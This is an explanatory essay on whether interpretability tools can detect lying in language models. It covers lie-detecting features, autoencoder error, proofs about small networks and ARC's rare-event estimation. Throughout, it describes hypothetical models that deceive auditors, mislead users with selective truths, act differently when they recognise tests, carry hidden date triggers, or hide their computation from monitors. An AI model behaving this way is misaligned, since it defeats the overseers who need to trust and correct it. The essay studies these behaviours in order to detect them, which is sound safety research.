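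One risk of this approach is that someone who searches long enough can find a link between almost any two things, so a link explains a neuron's behaviour only if it makes a prediction that can be tested. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, Cammarata now thinks that the neuron for cats and cars was responding to a V shape they share. Researchers can test this by showing the neuron V shapes that aren't part of a cat or a car.

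In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) avoid part of this problem by sorting a neuron's activity by what it does in circuits rather than by whether the texts seem alike. They found that most neurons in another Qwen model have a single role or one that matters far more than the rest. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the model's specialised blocks at each step, its prediction error rose by only 2.9%.

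*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) pointed out that this result came from one model, and repeated the measurement on 23 other models or variants with the same 2.9% limit. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma model needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest, so anyone trying to follow its computation would have far more to read.

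Shone and Dunlap similarly found that a model usually gets a fact wrong only after changes to many neurons, though those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. Individual neurons may therefore be interpretable even when the mechanism as a whole is hard to follow.

The dispute is mainly about how much this work helps with alignment. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch and said it doesn't make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton thought it gave the public an unrealistic picture of the field, and Neel Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture. Cammarata replied that the work isn't a full solution and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

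There is some evidence that choosing neurons by their labels and outputs is useful in practice, particularly when nobody has labelled examples. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used neurons chosen this way to detect harmful text. The neurons did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also steered models about as well as trained methods did, and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours.

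None of this settles whether labels are reliable when the behaviour is lying. One can label a neuron that adds "John" in a word and check that label against the output. Deception involves a belief, an intention and an audience, so it may depend on a combination of neurons that each have a clear and innocent label. A lie detector would therefore need the combinations that Cammarata leaves open.

### Descriptions written by another model

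A large model has too many neurons for people to label by hand, so researchers increasingly use other models to write the labels. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents experiment on neurons and describe them, then tested the descriptions. A judge model used them to predict whether a neuron would be active in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random text. The descriptions also let a model simulate a neuron's strong activations well enough to repair 73% of the repairable damage from removing that neuron. They also helped a model write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

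The 95% result comes from the least demanding of these tests. Random text might be a recipe or a football report, so the description "characters deceiving each other" would distinguish lies from random text even if the neuron responded to all fiction. Labels for features in random networks can also pass this kind of test. The label needs testing against close alternatives, such as the quiz and the truthful character. Simulation is better evidence because it checks the description against what the neuron contributes to the model.

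A **natural language autoencoder** goes further by describing a model's activations in sentences. One model writes the description, and another tries to reconstruct the activations from it alone. If the reconstruction is good, the description must contain information about the activations. This is appealing for thought logging because a sentence can express who is deceiving whom, which a list of feature strengths can't.

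But the description could be false, because reconstruction rewards it only for being informative to the second model. Suppose the first model writes "the assistant plans to deceive the user" whenever the assistant plays a villain, and the second learns to turn that sentence into role-play activations. The reconstruction would be excellent even though the sentence was false. The first model could also guess the topic from the activations and make up a plausible motive that would be hard for a person to check.

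Researchers can test such a sentence by changing it. They could replace "plans to hide that the capital is Paris" with "plans to say that the capital is Paris", reconstruct the activations from the new version and copy them into the model. If the model then says "Paris", the words have some connection with what it does. Researchers would also need to change the wording but keep the meaning, because a hidden code could depend on the exact words. If "intends to conceal" and "plans to hide" produced opposite answers, the two models wouldn't be using the sentence in the sense a reader would understand.

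## Scope: from a mechanism found to a danger ruled out

Suppose the lying feature passes every test so far. It is part of how the model lies, and "lying" is the right word for it. A safety team now has a new transcript in which the feature is inactive, and would like to conclude that the model was honest. Whether it can depends on which of these claims the researchers have established:

- **Existence.** The model contains a mechanism that produces lies.
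- **Local cause.** This mechanism causes lies on the inputs in the tests.
- **Absence.** No other mechanism causes lies on any input.

The researchers' results are evidence that a mechanism exists and that it causes the behaviour in the cases studied, but they are little evidence that other mechanisms are absent. One example is enough to show that something exists, but showing that it doesn't requires ruling out every place it could be. Similarly, someone who catches a mouse and blocks its hole knows how that mouse got in, but not whether there are other mice.

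Safety often requires the claim that a danger is absent. In *Interpretability Dreams* (2023), Anthropic co-founder Olah gives "a model will never lie" as an example of a claim people would like to be able to make. Olah points out that machine learning normally deals with averages over a distribution of inputs, whereas the concern here is worst-case behaviour on inputs unlike those in the tests.

Finding a feature linked to harmful behaviour isn't much of a warning by itself either. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) reports features in Claude 3 Sonnet for deception, power-seeking, sycophancy and unsafe code, but cautions that their existence shouldn't change anyone's view of how dangerous models are. A model needs some representation of deception to explain why an email is a scam, for example. To judge the danger, researchers would have to study when such features are active and which circuits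 they belong to.

### From an inactive feature to an honest model

"The lying feature is silent, so the model is honest" sounds like a single step, but it depends on several premises:

1. The SAE shows the feature as inactive on this transcript.
2. Whenever the feature's mechanism produces a lie, the SAE shows the feature as active.
3. Every lie the model tells comes from that mechanism.
4. A model that isn't lying is being honest.
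5. So the model is being honest.

The team can check the SAE's reading directly. But the second and third premises can't both be true, because the feature was inactive in 5 of the 100 lying transcripts.

Even a perfect record in the tests wouldn't establish that every lie comes from one mechanism, because other parts of the model may be able to produce the same behaviour, as self-repair shows. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) lists inferring "the circuit" from "a circuit that produces this behaviour" among the field's common errors.

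The premise about honesty is false whatever the experiments show, because a model can mislead without lying. A model asked whether a program passes its tests could list the nine tests the program passed and leave out the one it failed. Every statement would be true, so a perfect lie detector would flag nothing, but the user would wrongly believe that the program passed every test.

The team can still draw a weaker conclusion. If the detection rates from the tests hold for the new transcript, an inactive feature makes a lie less likely, and the team can calculate by how much.

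### What the autoencoder leaves out

Some lies may not show up in the SAE's features at all. An SAE only approximates a model's activations, and the difference is its reconstruction error:

*e* = *h* − (*z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + *z*₃*d*₃ + …)

*Methodological disaster zone* explains that the error comes from requiring only a few features to be active at once. Without that requirement, an SAE could copy the activations almost perfectly, but the copy would be no easier to interpret than the original.

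Ablating the lying feature left the SAE error in place, so the remaining lies could depend on information in that error. *What is the functional role of SAE errors* describes a similar problem for circuits, where the error becomes a black box in the middle of the diagram, and suggests that the error may be impossible to eliminate.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the error in SAEs for three open models. A weighted sum of the activations, with fixed weights, predicted about half of the error, which suggests that the SAEs were missing whole features that they could in principle have learned.

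In the middle layers, the other half of the error stayed roughly the same size as the SAEs grew, as long as the number of active features was fixed. Engels and colleagues think this trend will continue, in which case larger SAEs won't remove this part of the error. When they replaced the model's activations with the SAE's approximation, both halves made the model's predictions worse, roughly in proportion to their size. Larger and smaller SAEs were also least accurate on the same passages, so comparing two sizes is a poor way to find what both miss.

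Training an SAE on a narrower range of text recovers some of the missing features. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) found that general-purpose SAEs left more linearly predictable structure in their error than SAEs trained on clinical text. A safety team could likewise train an SAE on transcripts of lies, but the SAE would learn only from the kinds of lie in those transcripts.

A small average error is weak evidence that an SAE has missed nothing dangerous, because the average gives almost no weight to rare events. Suppose an SAE leaves 20% of the variation in the activations unexplained, and has no feature for a second kind of lie that occurs on one token in a million. Even if the missing feature accounted for a tenth of the variation on those tokens, learning it would reduce the unexplained share only from 20% to 19.99999%, so training would barely favour adding it. Features this rare are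 probably common. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) gives the example of people with a modest public profile. Language models contain information about them, even though their names presumably make up far less than a millionth of the training text.

### Listing every feature

*Toy Models of Superposition* also proposes a way to support claims that something is absent from a model. If researchers could identify every feature in a model, they could go through the list and make claims about all of them, which would cover dangers nobody had thought to look for. This became known as enumerative safety. In the version that *Securing the Future of GenAI* (2024) describes, a model is safe if all its features are safe and suitable for its task, and unsafe if any feature is harmful or does something unknown. Olah hopes for something similar but calls it vague and highly speculative.

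Any model that can recognise a scam would fail that version of the test. *Toy Models of Superposition* acknowledges the problem in a footnote and suggests a subtler claim, that no deception feature takes part in certain circuits. For example, a developer might try to show that deception features do not influence the circuit a model uses to report its own actions to the user.

The list would be long. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay by a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, notes that Anthropic's researchers thought a model might have orders of magnitude more features than the 34 million in one of their SAEs. A person spending one minute on each would need about 280 working years to check just those 34 million. AI systems could do much of this work, but they would also need to check combinations, and 34 million features form almost 580 trillion pairs.

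Features that are harmless individually can cause harm in combination. A customer-service model might have three features. The first is active when a customer has no way to check a claim, the second is active when a refund would cost the company money, and the third makes the model's wording more persuasive. All three have legitimate uses, and someone inspecting them individually would approve them. But if the first two together activate the third, the model will be most persuasive with customers who are owed a refund and can't tell when it is misleading them.

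The task might be smaller than these numbers suggest. Olah hopes that features form families, such as a family with one feature for each word in each language, which researchers could understand together, much as one can understand a database without reading every entry. Researchers also wouldn't have to check every pair of features if they could tell from the weights which ones can affect each other.

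These replies don't help if some of what a model does involves no features of the expected kind. The essay from DeepMind gives three reasons to doubt that a catalogue of features could be complete:

- A model might represent coloured shapes with three features for colour and three for shape. A large enough SAE could instead learn nine features, one for each combination, so a longer list can be a worse description of the model.
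- A feature might have no meaning apart from its role in a computation, like the variable that counts repetitions in a computer program. Looking at the texts that activate it wouldn't reveal what it does.
- A model might follow a rule without representing it. A chess program could move knights correctly because of many small habits, none of which states how knights move.

The chess case is the most worrying for safety. If training rewarded a model for pleasing its users, the model could develop many small habits that together mislead them, and no feature for deception would appear on the list.

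Listing neurons instead of SAE features would solve the problem of completeness for part of the model, since the number of neurons is known and there is no reconstruction error. Recent evidence that most neurons have one main function makes this approach more attractive than it was in 2022. But it doesn't solve the problem of combinations. *Securing the Future of GenAI* cites work in which groups of neurons were better units of analysis than single neurons.

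### Carrying a result over to new inputs

After release, a model will meet inputs that the researchers never tried. Joshi and colleagues give refusals as an example. If changing a model's activations makes it refuse more often in an experiment, that shows the change works under those conditions, but not that it will work on a new jailbreak, a prompt that tricks a model into ignoring its restrictions.

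They also examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that readers could take about half of the claims to mean more than the evidence supported. Some papers, for instance, generalised from a single set of inputs. The count depended on how one reads words such as "encodes", so it measures the risk of misunderstanding and not how many claims were wrong.

Statisticians call the conditions for carrying a causal result from one setting to another *transportability*. An invented example shows what can go wrong. Suppose the prompts used to test the lying feature were of two kinds, and users send the same two kinds in different proportions:

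| Kind of prompt | Share of tests | Share after release | Lying rate with the feature | Lying rate without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 90% | 10% | 42% | 3% |
| Negotiations | 10% | 90% | 22% | 23% |

In the tests, removing the feature reduces lying from 40% to 5% overall, as the researchers reported, but after release only from 24% to 21%. The model has not changed, and the original result was correct.

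The team could have predicted this by calculating the effect for each kind of prompt and weighting it by how often users send that kind:

effect after release = sum over kinds of (share after release × effect in tests)

Here that gives 0.1 × 39 − 0.9 × 1 = 3 percentage points. But the calculation assumes that the team divided the prompts in the way that matters, the tests included every kind users will send, and the effect on each kind stays the same after release. A new kind of lie would violate the second assumption, and a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test would violate the third.

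Experiments suggest that results may not transfer to new inputs or models. Joshi and colleagues cite studies in which edits to a model's knowledge stopped working when someone rephrased the question, and others in which probes, including those on SAE features, failed when the inputs changed. Most of Cooney's lie detectors also transferred poorly to models with hidden beliefs, although MacDiarmid and colleagues' probe did transfer to the hidden year trigger. Researchers therefore have to test each detector on the inputs in question. They can't yet do this with confidence for strategic deception because, as Smith and colleagues argue, they lack clear examples of it.

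### When lies are rare

Suppose the detection rates do carry over, so the feature is active in 95% of lying transcripts and 2% of honest ones. Suppose also that the model now lies in one transcript out of 10,000. A million transcripts would then produce these results:

| | Feature active | Feature inactive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Honest | 19,998 | 979,902 | 999,900 |
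| Total | 20,093 | 979,907 | 1,000,000 |

Only 95 of the 20,093 alarms are real, or about one in 210. Just 2% of honest transcripts trigger an alarm, but there are 9,999 honest transcripts for every lie, so false alarms far outnumber real ones. In the researchers' original collection, where half the transcripts were lies, 95 of 97 alarms were real.

For half the alarms to be real, the feature could be active in only about one honest transcript in 10,500. The researchers couldn't establish such a low rate with 100 honest transcripts. Even the 2% is uncertain, since 2 false alarms in 100 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.2% to 7%. Across that range, between about one alarm in 26 and one in 740 would be real.

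The alarm is still useful because it reduces a million transcripts to about 20,000 and keeps 95 of the 100 lies, so the team can run a slower and more expensive check on what remains. If that second check caught 90% of those lies and wrongly flagged 1% of the honest transcripts, about 285 transcripts would be left, few enough for people to read, and about 86 of them would contain lies.

The calculation also shows how much an inactive feature lowers the chance of a lie. Among the transcripts without an alarm, about one in 196,000 contains a lie, compared with one in 10,000 overall. That is about a twentyfold reduction, but the team had to know the overall rate already to calculate the lower one. If the model lied in half its transcripts, about one in 21 of those without an alarm would still contain a lie.

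### Whether interpretability can be reliable enough

Some people hope for much more than a twentyfold improvement. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has written that looking inside models might let us block all jailbreaks systematically, instead of discovering them one at a time. Some also argue that only interpretability can show that a model is honest, because a capable model can tell its testers whatever they want to hear, but faking its internal computation should be much harder.

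Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind used to accept this argument but rejected it in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), because the argument holds behavioural tests to a standard that interpretability can't meet either. Nanda suggests that high reliability might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, and doesn't expect current lines of research to achieve that for superintelligent systems.

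Several of Nanda's reasons concern what interpretability tools leave unexplained. SAEs have errors and miss things, and researchers have no independent record of what a model is doing to check their progress against. A model seems to have a long tail of special cases and half-learned habits alongside its clean structure. Nobody knows whether ruling out deception would require understanding 90% of a model or 99.99%. A sufficiently capable model might also learn to arrange its computation so that the tools can't read it.

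Nanda is more hopeful about using interpretability to show that a model *is* misaligned, which requires showing only that a mechanism for misaligned behaviour exists. If researchers found a mechanism that made a model lie to its auditors, and confirmed it by other means, the developer would have good reason to delay the release. Failing to find one would be much weaker evidence that the release was safe.

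A commenter on *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* suggested a way to avoid having to prove that a model contains no deception. If researchers understood 99.9% of the model, they could run only that part and leave out the 0.1% where deception might be. Another commenter replied that a sparse autoencoder's approximation can carry unwanted information in the exact strengths of its features, and that parts which make sense individually may behave unexpectedly together.

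Following the suggestion would also make a model perform much worse with the SAEs discussed in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*. Bushnaq estimates that replacing the activations at a single layer with an SAE's approximation usually makes a model's predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power.

An important exception to Nanda's forecast is that large numbers of AI researchers might make breakthroughs that people can't foresee, or simply inspect every SAE feature in detail. Inspecting every feature could get them through the whole list, but they would still need methods for handling combinations of features and whatever the SAE leaves out.

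The main reply to Nanda's pessimism is one that Nanda also makes. A check doesn't have to be highly reliable to be worth having, provided it catches some of what the other checks miss. For two checks,

P(both miss a lie) = P(the first misses it) × P(the second misses it, given that the first did)

Suppose a monitor that reads the chain of thought misses 20% of lies and the lying feature misses 5%. If their failures are independent, only 1% of lies go undetected when both are used. If the monitor misses every lie that the feature misses, 5% go undetected, the same as with the feature alone. In either case, using both catches more lies than using the monitor alone.

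There is some reason to expect the failures to differ. *What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop*, from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, points out that a monitor that reads only outputs can't use knowledge the model has but doesn't express. Such a monitor also has to be trustworthy and at least as capable as the model it checks. An internal detector avoids the first limitation and may avoid the second. Even so, FAR.AI's *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* describes deploying an untrusted model with lie detection as the only protection as risky.

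The protection the combination gives depends on how often the second check misses lies that the first has also missed. A team can measure this rate on lies it has prompted a model to tell, but the rate may differ for lies the model tells without such prompting. If the team developed both checks on the same 100 transcripts, it should be especially wary of multiplying their error rates, because both may miss any kind of lie absent from those transcripts.

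## Prediction and proof: explanations judged by what can be derived from them

A safety team that wants to know how often a model will lie after release usually runs it many times and counts the lies. Some researchers think an explanation is good to the extent that someone can use it to derive such facts about the model's behaviour with less computation, or more accurately, than by running the model. The lying feature does badly by this standard. Removing it cuts lying from 40% to 5%, but the researchers studying it learned both figures by running the model with and without it, and could not have calculated either beforehand from their explanation.

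The most direct way to derive such facts from an explanation is to make it part of a proof.

### A proof about finding the largest number

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each model had one layer with a single attention head and no MLP block. The models' average accuracy was 99.92%.

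Proving this figure requires no understanding of the models. Four numbers can form 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) inputs, so a computer can run a model on every one and count the right answers. The record of that computation is a proof, but a very long one, and with ten numbers instead of four it would have to cover more than a billion billion inputs.

To find shorter proofs, Gross and colleagues worked out how the models do the task. The attention head attends about 3.4 times as strongly to a number as to the next lower integer, and it copies whatever it attends to. Given 50, 12, 31 and 7, it attends almost entirely to 50 and outputs 50, and the order of the numbers hardly matters.

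This structure lets a proof skip most of the inputs. Because the head takes a weighted average over the numbers, a model that gets certain simple inputs right must also get more complicated ones right. For 50, 12, 31, 7, the simple inputs keep the largest and last numbers and add at most one other number from the list, as in 50, 12, 12, 7 and 50, 31, 31, 7. The proof therefore checks combinations of three numbers instead of four and can reuse much of the arithmetic. An even shorter proof relies on the head giving more weight to larger numbers, whatever the last number is. It groups all the numbers well below the largest, assumes the most damaging one is present, and checks only combinations of two.

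These are the averages over the 151 models:

| What the proof checks | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Every input | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Combinations of three numbers | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Combinations of two numbers | about 2 million | 70.2% |

The guarantee gets weaker because a proof has to assume the worst about anything the explanation leaves open. An ordinary ablation would fill in averages, or activations from another input, but a proof in effect fills in whatever values would hurt the model most. The models' accuracy doesn't depend on the proof, so the missing 30 percentage points in the last row measure how much of that accuracy the row's proof fails to account for.

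Better understanding can recover some of the loss without making the proof longer. In its plain form, the proof with combinations of two numbers guarantees only 34.9%. It takes the worst case of two parts of the calculation separately, so the same input number can have a different value in each. Knowing which numbers each part mainly depends on avoids much of this and raises the guarantee to 70.2%.

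Gross and colleagues also found that more faithful explanations gave tighter guarantees. Several of their 102 proof strategies assume that the head's attention depends only on the size of each number. This is nearly true of all the models, but it is closer to true for some than for others. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantees tended to be strongest for the models that fit the assumption best. The strength of the guarantee is therefore a measure of faithfulness that doesn't require choosing between kinds of ablation.

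*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) proposes scoring other causal explanations in the same way. A verifier program takes the model's weights and an explanation, and returns a level of performance that the model is guaranteed to reach. A guarantee close to the model's actual performance shows that the explanation is accurate, and a short computation shows that it is simple. In Gross and colleagues' proofs, the verifier's mathematics holds for any weights a model of the same design could have, so a bad explanation can weaken the guarantee but can't make it false.

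The method can also distinguish between two explanations of the same network. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) studied networks that learn to combine elements of a mathematical group, such as the rotations and reflections of a shape. According to an earlier explanation, each neuron gives the same value to whole families of inputs. A newer one describes the circuit in more detail. In one example, a proof based on the newer explanation guaranteed 100% accuracy, while a proof based on the earlier one could not guarantee any accuracy above 0%. The earlier explanation may still be true, but it has too little detail for the proof to rule out the network getting every answer wrong.

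### Why the proofs stay small

Gross and colleagues struggled to bound the error even in a one-layer model. The attention calculation multiplies several matrices, each of which is roughly a simple pattern plus a little noise. When they simplified each matrix separately and assumed the noise combined in the worst possible way, their limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the resulting guarantee worthless. They suspect that in many networks there is no short explanation for why small errors don't build up, in which case no short proof is possible.

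People also had to write each proof by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how to generate one, in principle, from a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that describes many layers at once with a single set of features. The proof considers features one at a time at each neuron, so it loses accuracy wherever several act on the same neuron. In an ordinary crosscoder for a small story-writing model, the strongest feature accounted for about 30% of the total feature strength at a neuron. A penalty during training raised this to 80%, though the crosscoder then reproduced the activations somewhat less well. The method can now give a meaningful guarantee for one MLP layer, but not for the whole model.

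Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, ask for the more modest guarantee that an SAE or transcoder stays close to the model on every input near a given sentence. In one of their examples, the strongest features for a request were about cultivating a pathogen, but after a slight paraphrase the strongest features were about workplace culture. An auditor who relied on the features would have let the paraphrased request through.

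They represent all the ways of replacing words with synonyms as a region in the space of activations, then prove a limit on how far the SAE can be from the model anywhere in that region. On GPT-2, the gap grew in later layers until, in their view, the features could no longer be meaningfully interpreted. Retraining one SAE with the proof in mind cut the provable gap by about 90%. Even so, only two or three of the 20 strongest features could be proven to survive every such change of wording. This may be partly because the model itself is sensitive to wording, since replacing a single word with a synonym changed its next-token prediction 21% of the time.

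A result of this kind would show that no choice of synonyms could switch off the lying feature in one particular transcript. It wouldn't cover a lie on another subject. It also wouldn't cover the whole network, because current verifiers can't follow a region of inputs through every layer of a language model. Ladner and Althoff had to construct a new region at each layer.

### Rates too low to measure

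If proofs about large models are out of reach, a team can go back to counting. Suppose it draws 3,000 prompts at random from the ones users send, and the model doesn't lie on any of them. If the true rate of lying were one in 1,000, the chance of such a clean result would be

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

so the team can say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about one in 1,000. More generally, *N* clean tests limit the rate to about 3/*N*. A model that handles a million conversations a day could still lie in a thousand of them. Limiting the rate to one in a million would take about three million clean tests, and the whole calculation assumes that the prompts after release resemble the ones in the test.

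The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research group, wants to estimate much lower rates than sampling can. Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* explains how this could work. Suppose a developer has a detector that examines a model's output and reports a catastrophe only if three conditions all hold. Suppose also that someone has studied the model and its inputs closely enough to know that the conditions are independent, and that each holds for one input in a million. Then

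P(catastrophe) = 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

Finding this rate by sampling the catastrophe itself would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Estimating the three conditions separately takes about three million, but the result is valid only if the conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, the true rate would be one in a million, a trillion times higher. Three million runs would also be far too few to distinguish conditions that coincide once in a trillion runs from independent ones, so the evidence for independence has to come from the structure of the model.

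A model's internal structure could also reveal a danger that no test has triggered. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, imagines a model that behaves well until it infers that the year is 2032. Testers could change the dates on newspaper articles, but a capable model might detect that other details didn't fit. The model might have three neurons that each check a different detail, such as who is president. Hilton hopes an algorithm could detect that bad behaviour would follow if all three were active, even if nobody could write an article that triggered it.

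Such an estimate usually rests on a **heuristic argument**, which treats quantities as independent until someone gives a reason not to. A simple example predicts that there are infinitely many twin primes (pairs of primes that differ by 2) by taking the known frequency of primes and treating "*n* is prime" and "*n* + 2 is prime" as independent. They aren't quite independent, because *n* and *n* + 2 are always both even or both odd, and anyone who notices this can correct the estimate. Unlike a proof, a heuristic argument can be wrong in this way, but it can also reach conclusions that a proof can't.

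The difference matters for the noise that Gross and colleagues could not overcome. Suppose 100 parts of a network each add an error of 0.01, up or down. In the worst case, the errors all go the same way and add up to 1. If they are independent, the total is typically around 0.1. A proof has to allow for an error of 1, while a heuristic argument can use 0.1 unless someone finds a reason for the errors to line up. Gross and colleagues suggest relaxing their own standard in this way. The Alignment Research Center's *max of k writeup* (2024) tries this on a similar model that reads ten numbers. It estimates the model's accuracy separately for each possible largest number, then averages the estimates, weighting each by how often that number is the largest.

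### The matching sampling principle

ARC's central conjecture is that an algorithm with the right explanation can always do at least as well as sampling. It needs a few symbols:

- *M* is the network, including any detector attached to it, and *θ* is its weights.
- *x* is a random input. *c* is a **context**, another part of the input, which stays fixed while *x* varies.
- *π* is the explanation, a string of data at most about as long as *θ*.
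- *ε* is the tolerance. A smaller *ε* demands a more accurate estimate but allows more time.
- *G* is the estimator, an algorithm that takes *θ*, *π*, *c* and *ε* and estimates the average output of *M* over all *x*.

Write *A*(*c*) for the true average in context *c*, and *V*(*c*) for the variance, which measures how widely the outputs spread around that average. The **matching sampling principle** holds that for every network design there is an estimator *G*, and for every *θ* there is an explanation *π*, such that for every *ε*:

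1. **Run time.** *G* takes no longer than about 1/*ε*² runs of the network.
2. **Squared error.** Averaged over random contexts, (*G* − *A*(*c*))² is at most *ε*² × *V*(*c*).
3. **Method.** *G* is mechanistic.

With *ε* = 0.01, the estimator has the time it takes to run the network 10,000 times, and it must be as accurate as the average of 10,000 random outputs. If the model lies on half its inputs, *V* is 0.25 and the typical error is half a percentage point.

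Without the context, *π* could just state the answer, such as "the average is 0.0003", and *G* could print the number. ARC prevents this by asking about contexts drawn at random after *π* is complete. If contexts are 100 bits long, there are about 10³⁰ of them, far too many to list an answer for each in a string no longer than the weights. For a language model, *c* might be a company's instructions to its assistant and *x* a customer's message. The explanation would then have to help with instructions that nobody had in mind when producing it.

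ARC hasn't defined "mechanistic", which is harder to define than the conditions on time and error. Ordinary sampling already satisfies those two conditions, so the principle would be true but pointless without the "mechanistic" condition.

In one of ARC's examples, the only available explanation suggests that a network's average output is 0, but the network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested, each a string of *n* bits. Sampling would give an estimate of about 1. A mechanistic estimator should answer 100/2ⁿ, counting the 100 known outputs as 1 and keeping the estimate of 0 for the rest, because nothing in the explanation implies that the other outputs are also 1. If the network outputs 1 on every input, ARC believes that there is a short explanation of why, and the estimator may answer 1 only after receiving it.

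Michael Winer, in the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, states the rule as never assuming that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. An estimator may examine randomly chosen inputs, but it may not generalise from them without a reason. This restriction would be odd for an opinion poll, but it matters for an AI model that may recognise tests, because such a model would exploit the assumption the rule forbids. Winer also applies the rule to the model's components, since deception could depend on how several harmless-looking parts interact.

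Hilton says that ARC's researchers can classify nearly any algorithm as mechanistic or not, but can't yet state a definition that others could apply. Their ability to classify algorithms is enough to guide research inside one group. But the lack of a definition makes the principle hard for outsiders to refute, because whether a supposed counterexample counts could depend on whether ARC accepts the method as mechanistic.

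### Random networks and trained ones

The best results so far are for untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) covers plain stacks of layers with random weights and random numbers as inputs. Its algorithm works out how the whole distribution of activations changes from layer to layer, instead of running inputs through the network. It keeps a summary at each layer, starting with the averages and how pairs of activations vary together, and adds more complicated relationships if there is time.

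Wu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of layers and a wide enough network, one version of this method needs less computation than sampling by a factor proportional to the width. In experiments on networks 256 units wide, the best versions had around 1,000 times less squared error than sampling for the same computation with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times less with four. With eight layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

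The advantage is largest for rare events. If an event has a small probability *p*, estimating it from *N* samples gives an expected squared error of about *p*/*N*, while guessing zero gives *p*². Sampling is therefore worse than guessing zero whenever *p* is below 1/*N*. Wu and colleagues' method used about as much computation as 5,695 samples and had an error of less than 30% for events with a probability of about one in 570,000, a hundredth of the 1/*N* limit.

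This is an achievement, since sampling is very hard to beat. But a random network has no learned structure, so *π* can be empty. The experiments show that an estimator can work in that case, but leave open whether anyone can find *π* for a network that has learned structure.

Results on trained networks have been much weaker. Hilton describes tests on small language models with one, two or four layers. The task was to estimate how often a model would rank a certain token first, when the true rate was between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The best method that used internal activations beat ordinary sampling, but it did worse than sampling methods that search for inputs likely to produce the token and then correct the estimate for that search.

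The Alignment Research Center (ARC) also trains tiny networks on simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. Its *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, is a collection of such networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. The largest that ARC believed it more or less fully understood had 32 parameters. It put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 but failed. In ARC's account of its 2025 work, even the next step up, a network with two layers in which only the second is trained, remained a research problem.

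ARC has since turned part of the problem into a public contest in which entrants estimate the average activations of random networks. Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* lists a prize pool of at least $100,000. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* describes the second phase, which used networks 1,024 units wide and 16 layers deep and closed in October 2026. The organisers started with random networks because they are a manageable first case, whereas AIcrowd calls trained networks "remarkably hard". Even on random networks, ARC's existing methods break down as depth grows.

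### Christiano's two bets

Paul Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026 and explained why in *Returning to ARC*. Christiano gives a 20–30% chance that existing methods for aligning and controlling AI will break down before it becomes broadly superhuman. Companies can penalise bad behaviour in training, but a model might learn to avoid the penalty, in which case more training of the same kind wouldn't help. Christiano considers ARC's approach the most promising single backup.

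The plan depends on two bets. One is that all computational phenomena have good explanations. Christiano argues that when physicists or mathematicians find a surprising pattern, they can nearly always explain it eventually, at least well enough for their calculations to roughly match experiment. Anyone can test how many of a set of mathematics problems GPT-5.6 solves, but nobody can derive that number from its weights. Christiano thinks such models are only more complicated than other systems, not an exception, and considers this bet very likely to succeed.

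The riskier assumption is that finding an explanation isn't much harder than finding the phenomenon. Mathematicians discovered and explained patterns by hand. Training now discovers far more complicated patterns automatically, so perhaps a similar automatic search could explain them. Christiano puts the chance of this below 50%.

The history of mathematics supports the second bet less strongly than the first. People eventually explained a great many patterns, but the second bet requires that explaining a pattern take about as much effort as discovering it, and a pattern that one person notices in an afternoon can take others decades to explain.

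Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its work obsolete. Those goals include finding explanations automatically, making the method work for models trained on real-world data, and answering questions that sampling can't. Including smaller benefits, he expects the next few years of work to reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of per cent in relative terms, for example from 20% to 19.6%. If the approach fails, he sees a significant chance that ARC will know within 6 to 12 months.

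### Whether anyone can find the explanation

An explanation is no use to a developer if it would take too long to find. In an older post, *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, the Alignment Research Center admitted that there was no simple, intuitive reason to expect the search to be manageable.

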